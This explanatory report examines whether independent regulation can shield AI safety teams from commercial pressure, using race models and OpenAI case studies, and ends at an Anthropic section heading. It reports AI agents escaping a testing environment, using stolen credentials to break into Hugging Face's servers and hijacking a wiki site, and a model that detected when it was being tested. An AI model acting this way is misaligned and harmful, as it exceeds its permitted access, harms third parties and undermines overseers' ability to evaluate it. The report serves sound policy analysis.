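# Can Independent Regulation Protect AI Safety Teams from Commercial Pressure?

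## Safety teams, competition, and what protection would mean

AI safety teams are the employees of AI companies who test models for dangers, design safeguards, and advise on whether training or release should go ahead. The teams with the most at stake work for frontier developers, the companies (often called labs) that train models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Laws define this group by computing power, revenue, or both. A developer's safety framework is its written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Safety staff supply these findings, and a bad one can cost the company money. Commercial pressure is the loss of revenue, investment, or market position that a company expects from delay or from spending on safety.

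One proposed remedy is independent oversight, meaning scrutiny by a body that the company does not appoint, cannot dismiss, and does not pay at its own discretion. Real arrangements vary in how independent they are and in what they protect. For example, a law can protect an employee's job while management ignores the employee's advice, and a regulator can delay a release without knowing who inside the company objected to it.

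### Four routes of pressure

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all then at OpenAI, lists what careful development involves. A company tests the safety and security of its systems while building them and evaluates their social impact before release. It must also be willing to abandon projects that fail a high bar, and to delay a release until it has established that the system poses no risk to the public. A safety team can do the testing, but management usually decides whether to abandon a project or delay a release. Competition affects all of these steps.

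Commercial pressure affects safety testing through staff and computing power. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a lab's computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. All three use the same chips, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Gan's baseline gives half to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers, but these shares are modeling assumptions, not data from any company. Staff are also scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast script that argues for a slowdown, lists the best researchers among the things a company loses to rivals each week it holds back.

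The second route is time for testing. A September 2026 opinion piece in the Financial Express says that if OpenAI gives its next model six more months of safety tests while Anthropic or Google does not slow down, OpenAI may lose its technical lead. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that same month. According to 80,000 Hours, about half the time Astra could detect that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company that they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI also had some favourable evidence. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of the company's internal benchmarks, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with the previous model to 3.4 percent with Astra. It is hard to say whether more months of testing would have shown if Astra was safe, since a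 model that can detect tests undermines long tests as well as short ones.

The third route is through authority over decisions. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and they find no structure that connects the three. A team with the right to recommend a delay does not thereby have the authority to impose one. They also point out that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A company in a hurry can therefore make many of these decisions before anyone asks the safety team for a verdict.

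Developers use models in their own work before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them. This internal deployment has no launch date on which a safety team could object. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many instances "internal safeguards have not been deployed." The issue may grow, since people at both OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to a November 2026 Axios report relayed by the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026). The report also says that many employees of the two companies no longer think it safe to release their most capable internal models.

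The last protection is freedom to report. Safety staff often learn of a problem before anyone else, and a company that fears losing customers or funding has a reason to keep it private. Employees can also lose money by speaking out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race, reportedly gave up unvested shares (Financial Express). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the alignment of its models, stayed in his job and said publicly that he puts the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above ten percent. Some staff therefore speak freely about danger in general, but test results on a particular unreleased model are more sensitive, and an overseer would most want to see those results. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an outside supervisor hold the names of those who challenged a decision, so that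 a junior employee could object without being punished.

### The race argument

Competition makes commercial pressure harder to resist. A company facing that pressure alone could choose to go slower, but a race removes much of that choice. Each developer cuts safety work because it expects rivals to gain if it does not, though all would prefer that everyone took more care. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in which competitive dynamics tied for the highest mean severity among 24 AI risks. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual. Catastrophic harm means,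 for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These figures are expert judgments rather than observed frequencies. When the experts assumed practical mitigations, their average estimate was no longer above 10 percent, which suggests that they thought the risk could be reduced.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

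Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and one of the *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams settle on one fifth, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the enmity between two teams falls to one half, both take full precautions.

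Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. In the two-team case with μ and *e* at 1, their formulas put the chance of disaster at one half when no team knows any capabilities and at two thirds when each team knows its own. This counts against the hope that disclosure will calm a race, although the result concerns knowledge of capabilities rather than of precautions.

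The model has a single prize, a single round, and a direct trade of safety for speed. Askell and colleagues assume only that coming first is worth more than coming second, and they concede that in many markets late entrants do better. If leading brings a moderate advantage, a company that cuts safety work improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. They argue that drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety. They expect these forces to be weaker for AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and regulators may know too little to set the minimum at the right level.

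### A worked example

Two labs, A and B, have each finished a model. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test longer or ship now. The numbers below are invented profits in arbitrary units, with Lab A's first in each pair.

| | Lab B tests longer | Lab B ships |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests longer | 6, 6 | 1, 10 |
| Lab A ships | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A earns 6 by testing and 10 by shipping. If B ships, A earns 1 by testing and 3 by shipping. A earns more by shipping either way, so shipping is its dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. Both labs therefore ship and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested.

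Trust does not help in this case. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will test. Askell and colleagues compare the expected value of each choice, which here is 1 + 5*p* for testing and 3 + 7*p* for shipping. Shipping is better by 2 when A is sure that B will ship, and by 4 when A is sure that B will test. A rival's promise to be careful therefore makes rushing more profitable, which is one reason to doubt voluntary restraint, including pledges like the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in 2026.

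A regulator could change this result by fining any lab that ships without the longer tests. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the fine. If it is above 4, testing becomes each lab's better choice whatever its rival does. With an expected penalty of 5, for example, a lab whose rival tests gets 5 from shipping and 6 from testing, while a lab whose rival ships gets −2 from shipping and 1 from testing. With an expected penalty of 3, each lab prefers to ship if the other tests and to test if the other ships, so one lab takes the risk of shipping and the lab that tests loses the market.

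The fine needed to achieve this depends heavily on the detection rate. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed 8, and if it catches a tenth, the fine must exceed 40. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general rule that a firm complies when compliance costs less than the detection probability times the sum of penalty and loss. In its example, an auditor who examines 8 of 20 controls, and who spots a fault in an examined control four times in five, has a 32 percent chance of catching a given fault in one audit and about 69 percent over three yearly audits. In the two-lab example, the fine would have to exceed 12.5 with one audit and about 5.8 with three, but three years is a long time to wait when the model is already on sale.

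An outside inspector may never discover that a company cut a test short, but the safety staff who ran the test know at once. If they can safely tell the regulator, the company is more likely to be caught, so existing fines become a stronger deterrent. Protecting staff from dismissal therefore improves enforcement as well as treating them fairly, provided their reports reach someone with the power to penalise the company.

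Fines have limits, however. Askell and colleagues observe that a company can lose no more than it can pay, so it may give too little weight to the largest harms, and a penalty that arrives after an irreversible accident is too late. They note that regulation can also remove the option to underinvest in safety. In the example, this means the lab cannot ship until someone else agrees.

### A rival outside the law

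Now suppose the law binds Lab A but cannot reach Lab B, perhaps because B is in another country. Nothing has changed for B, so it ships. A still tests, because shipping would carry an expected penalty above 4. A earns 1 while B earns 10. A's safety team gets its months of testing, and in that narrow sense the protection has worked.

The commercial pressure now falls on the law and the regulator, though. A would earn 3 if the law were repealed and 6 if it also bound B, so A should be willing to spend up to 2 on repeal and up to 5 on extending the law to B. Some of that money will go to lobbying, and some may go to persuading the regulator to be more lenient. If that persuasion succeeds, the result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

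People already make both kinds of argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes check a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond a state's borders. It adds that critics of AI rules, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Tom's Hardware describes the opposite strategy, in which OpenAI reportedly supports a push in the US Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading American ones by an estimated four months or so. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of concentrated corporate power, told the outlet that many of the labs' views on safety are genuine but that their commercial interest is also large. A regulator will seldom be able to separate the two from outside. Askell and colleagues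 add relocation as a third response. AI companies can generally move easily, so a national rule may lead governments to compete by offering lighter ones.

Gan's model suggests how much it could matter whether a rule covers every lab. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power goes to capability research. Faster research improves a lab's chance at a commercial prize but adds to a danger that would destroy all three. Under a common rule, a lab accepts another month of delay if it cuts that danger by at least 0.25 percent, the monthly rate at which the labs discount future profit. A racing lab requires a cut of about 8.3 percent, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and because each month saved improves its odds of the prize. Racing labs cross the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three stretches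 the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6 percent. If only one lab slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the chance falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of what the common rule achieves.

In Gan's model, when every lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it falls to about 4 percent. A guaranteed budget for the safety team still helps, but competition cancels part of the gain. Gan similarly notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. None of the model's numbers is a forecast.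 The 75 percent is one group's judgement for a worked scenario, the other inputs are mostly assumptions, and the source is a working paper by a single economist. The finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all is more believable than the size of the difference.

### What these models leave out

Customers may reward safety, although they do not in the worked example, and Gan's model leaves sales to customers out of the labs' payoffs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that have some market incentive to invest in safety, and still finds that the amount they choose differs from what would be best for the industry as a whole. It also shows that a legal minimum has no effect if it is below the level the market already produces. A law that only requires existing practice may therefore give safety teams no extra time for testing.

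Companies may also fear accidents. A lab that expects its release to add more than 4 to its own accident losses would test without any law. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the leader gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when the risk is low, but only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, so a law might only need to move the firms from racing to restraint. But firms have to believe in the danger, and much of the evidence for it comes from the safety teams whose findings are under pressure.

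Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time, which seems to contradict the result on information in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ mostly because of timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch and respond to each other, so cheating is less profitable when rivals can see an advance early. AI development goes on for years and looks more like the second model, which strengthens the argument for letting an overseer see internal deployment.

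There is less evidence from human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, and players tended to copy their rival's last move. These results fit the race argument, but the copying also means that careful play can spread. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that existing models rely too much on winner-takes-all races, and that shared testing platforms or profit-sharing agreements could favour cooperation. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis simplifies how real companies behave, since companies invest in safety by degrees, may underinvest unintentionally, and may disagree about whether anyone has broken an agreement.

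All of these models treat a lab as a single decision-maker, which is a larger omission for this report. They include no safety team whose advice management can overrule, and no employee deciding whether to call a regulator.

### Five questions for every case

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside an organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what the outsider can do when the two disagree. The routes of pressure and the two-lab example raise two more questions, about what staff may report and whether rivals face the same rule. All five questions apply to companies, older industries and proposed laws.

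1. Who can say no? The answer should name whoever can stop training, release or internal deployment, as opposed to advising against it. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop that nobody has ever used or tested as a claim rather than a fact.

2. Who appoints and pays the overseer? An embedded evaluator comes from an outside organisation and works inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. A verifier is a private body that the government licenses to check a developer's risk management. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own employees make safety findings on its behalf. All of them might run the same test, and the company has a different hold over each.

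3. What may staff tell the overseer? This covers confidential results as well as complaints, and it includes what happens afterwards to the person who spoke.

4. What follows a refusal? If the company can go ahead after a no, the cost of doing so has to exceed the gain, which in the example was 4.

5. Are rivals bound too? In the example, a lab that obeys the law and tests earns 6 if its competitor must do the same, and 1 if it need not.

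## OpenAI: safety staff protected only by company rules

For most of its history OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, answered all five questions with its own rules. It had a nonprofit board with power over the chief executive, a research team that was promised a share of computing power, a written safety framework, a staff advisory group, and a board safety committee. No AI law required these when OpenAI created them, and its leaders could change most of them.

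### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit all of humanity. It added a "capped profit" structure in 2019 to attract capital, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. On 17 November 2023 the board voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it considered him "not consistently candid" with directors. Altman returned within days, and new directors eventually replaced the old board (Caputo, 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*).

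The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but most employees would not accept the decision. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 percent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Several people known for their concern about safety apparently did not sign, including Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future AI systems. But even Leike called on the board to resign.

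The crisis is a poor test of whether a board can block a dangerous release, since the reported complaints were about Altman's honesty. He allegedly misled one director into thinking that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted Helen Toner off the board. The crisis does show that a formal power to dismiss someone has little effect when nearly all the staff side with that person.

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal." Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. Toner and McCauley, who had voted to remove Altman, responded that "resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable.

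In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in The Economist that AI firms cannot govern themselves. They reasoned that OpenAI was the company most likely to succeed, because its structure was designed to put its mission ahead of profit. Even there, they concluded, self-governance had not reliably withstood the pressure of profit, so governments had to step in. Both were parties to the dispute, and one failed board does not prove that every internal arrangement must fail. But their argument depends mainly on who held power at the end, which nobody disputes, and much less on whether Altman deserved to be dismissed.

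An outside regulator could not have decided who should run OpenAI, and the staff might have brought Altman back under any law. But OpenAI's employees could not have forced the regulator to resign, so it would have kept its powers after the directors lost theirs.

### Superalignment and its 20 percent

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, four times the share that Gan's model assumes for safety research. The team apparently never got it, according to a Fortune report cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Leike left in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute," according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety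 reassurances as top leaders exit*. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across the company.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work and that delaying releases to meet its safety bar was acceptable. They may well have meant it, but they gave no figure that anyone could hold them to. Even the 20 percent had been hard for outsiders to check, since only the company knew how many chips it had and who was using them.

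An outside body could have helped here more than it could have helped the board. An auditor with access to the company's records could have compared the promised share with actual use every few months and published the gap. If the promise had also been legally binding, OpenAI would have had to close the gap. But Leike also said he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, and an auditor can't settle that kind of disagreement. Gan's result on safety budgets is another reason for caution, because labs that have to spend more on safety may also spend more on racing.

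Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two whom the company had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company. Caputo wrote in October 2024 that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the change of board. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they no longer see the company's test results.

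### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

In December 2023, a month after the board crisis, OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Under this framework, a Preparedness team tests models for dangerous capabilities and reports to an internal Safety Advisory Group. According to Caputo, the advisory group then decides whether to send a case to OpenAI's leadership and board, and it can recommend safeguards. Leadership then chooses what to do, and the board can veto that choice or order something else.

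The main weakness Caputo finds is that the chief executive, after consulting the board, appointed the advisory group's members and chair. Membership rotated every year, and the framework listed no protection against removal for members of the group or the Preparedness team. If the team saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for advice on when to overrule the chief executive.

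The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, leaves the decision with the same people. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so the rule covers some of the risk from internal deployment. The advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Safety staff can therefore only advise against a release, and the leaders who can stop it are also responsible for revenue.

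OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month it dissolved Superalignment. According to Obsolete, the original members included Altman himself, other directors and five senior employees. By September 2024, Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, had become its chair, which gave the committee more distance from management. But Caputo argues that independent oversight has proved ineffective when it exists only at board level, and he wants protected staff lower in the company who report directly to the board.

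The Preparedness team has also changed leaders often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all." Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025 for a healthcare team, and OpenAI spread preparedness work over several teams. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI disputes this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

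None of these moves proves that commercial pressure played a part. Candela presented his as a return to hands-on building, and OpenAI says the advisory group's one-year leadership terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But the framework does not require management to get anyone's consent before moving the head of safety testing, so outsiders cannot easily tell a routine transfer from a punishment. If a regulator or even the board had to approve such a move, management would at least have to give a reason.

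Some of these rules now have a legal counterpart. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI still judges its own compliance with those extra practices.

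### A clause about rivals

The April 2025 revision also addressed competition. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It sets itself four conditions. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

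The case for the clause is that restraint achieves less once a rival has released an equally dangerous system. Users who want the dangerous capability can get it elsewhere, and the careful company loses customers for a small gain in safety. But this reasoning also makes the third condition easy to meet. Once one unsafe system is on the market, a second may seem to add little risk, and a third even less. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

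OpenAI's clause is more restrained than the labs' behavior in the two-lab example because it applies only after a rival has released something and limits how far OpenAI may go. But OpenAI itself decides whether all four conditions hold. An outside body could verify them, but it could not remove the reason for the clause unless it also had authority over the rival, so this protection might have weakened even under a strict national regulator.

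Testing time can come under pressure without any clause that allows it to be cut. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that its safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. No outside body had set a minimum testing period against which anyone could check either claim.

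### Caputo's proposal: independence within the lab

Caputo draws a narrower conclusion from the board crisis than Toner and McCauley do. He thinks self-regulation needs stronger internal institutions, modeled on US independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and it gets its money from interest on government securities instead of from Congress. Without these protections, a president might use the central bank to stimulate the economy before every election.

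He would make the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group "independent within the lab" in a similar way. Their members would be protected against removal, and the board would ratify their appointments, on which it is now only consulted. A separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work, so that standing up to the chief executive would not threaten their livelihoods. Board ratification would weaken the chief executive's control over what the board hears, and a separate fund might have spared Superalignment its struggle to get chips.

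Caputo concedes that protected safety teams would slow decisions and take resources from useful products. US courts have grown more hostile to independent agencies for much the same reason, that the agencies obstruct the executive. Caputo answers that a government's executive still serves the public, while a lab's profit motive can diverge from the public good, so the case for insulation is stronger for safety teams than for agencies.

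A harder problem is that every part of the proposal relies on the board. The board would ratify the appointments and support the protected staff, but OpenAI's board had lost a fight with the chief executive less than a year earlier. Caputo quotes the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who is sceptical that unusual corporate structures can restrain the profit motive. Tallarita thinks a company will get rid of any internal team unless some power built into its basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Caputo accepts much of this. He says that some external regulation would be necessary even if labs adopted his plan, and that democratic oversight protects the public better than internal rules.

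### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and get information for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

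OpenAI let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records. METR reported in late August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two groups had six days of access and that critics thought METR had received too little time and information. Nolan also describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew about it for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers made it public.

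OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing some training and starting to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. It also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20 percent to their computing needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to both the attack and early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards.

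These measures support the idea that fear of accidents can offset commercial pressure, although they came after the accident. A regulator might not have prevented the attack either. It would have had to know that the model was running without monitoring, probably from someone inside OpenAI.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation. Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation and on tests of whether models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jasmine Wang had co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

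The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with a dispute about chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps that many current models write out and that safety staff read for signs of misbehaviour. Over the summer, employees at several companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid these designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

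METR had meanwhile contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak warned that METR would get too little access.

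On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique in Astra that reportedly made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff suspected Greenblatt of the leak, and saw that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their chats with him. A week later OpenAI called Korbak, Balesni and Wang to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

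OpenAI says that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Its full statement of 9 October, printed in The Indian Express (2026), refers to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason it fired them. OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three mishandled.

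The three give different accounts of the reason they were given. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he points out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting work, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

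They also differ somewhat on motive. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes Balesni as saying he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said after the Journal's report appeared that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

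On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council. They ask OpenAI to embed outside safety auditors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, support open dialogue between its researchers and outside experts, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. They argue that when conduct that was normal one month becomes grounds for dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

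A research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, though Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The agreements ease the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, one of the four evaluators, but they are not evidence about why the firings happened.

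### What remains unverified

The public still does not know what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, which is the central fact of the case. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The letter mentions rumours about a board-level memo, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The researchers could have used disappearing messages to hide a leak or, as Korbak says, to follow ordinary security practice, so the messages do not settle the matter.

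OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR. But according to KJZZ, OpenAI said the mishandling went "beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was at least part of the complaint.

OpenAI did have secrets to protect. In October US agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that staff had been warning leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security.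 A company that tightens its controls after a lax period may well start to punish things it used to tolerate. This would fit both OpenAI's claim that the three broke its rules and their claim that the norms had shifted.

The case also resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Aschenbrenner claimed that the alleged leak was a pretext and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board, a claim that the newsletter writer Mowshowitz finds credible. But Mowshowitz also accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons in 2026 that it cannot easily make public.

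Caputo's removal protection might not have prevented the three researchers' dismissal. He proposed it for the Preparedness team and the advisory group, and such protection normally still allows dismissal for misconduct, which is what OpenAI alleges. Inside OpenAI, the board or its safety committee would have had to decide whether the misconduct was real. The researchers asked the committee for support in their letter only after they had lost their jobs.

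An outside body with legal powers could have examined the phones, the policies and the investigators' notes in confidence, then ruled on whether OpenAI had cause to dismiss the researchers. The researchers would have had specific allegations to answer, and OpenAI would not have had to reveal its model designs to the public. No such ruling is known. The law might not have protected the researchers anyway. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told his followers that California law generally protects employees who report to the government or inside the company, but does not protect disclosures to private groups and probably should not. If the researchers did pass secrets to a private organisation, a regulator might have upheld the dismissals.

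The effect on the remaining staff does not depend on who is right. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang fears that employees will not tell auditors what is going on. Both have an interest in saying so, and OpenAI insists that it encourages critical debate. But employees who have seen three colleagues dismissed for reasons the company will not specify cannot know which conversations could get them dismissed too. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without a regulator's permission by publishing the rules on outside contacts requested in the letter.

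## Anthropic's promise to pause and the voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to stop with its leaders each time a danger appears. Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models, tried to make part of that decision in advance. In 2023 it publicly committed to what it would do if its models became dangerous before it had safeguards ready. It withdrew the central commitment, a promise to pause, in February 2026, but still paused some of its training that summer.

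### The 2023 promise

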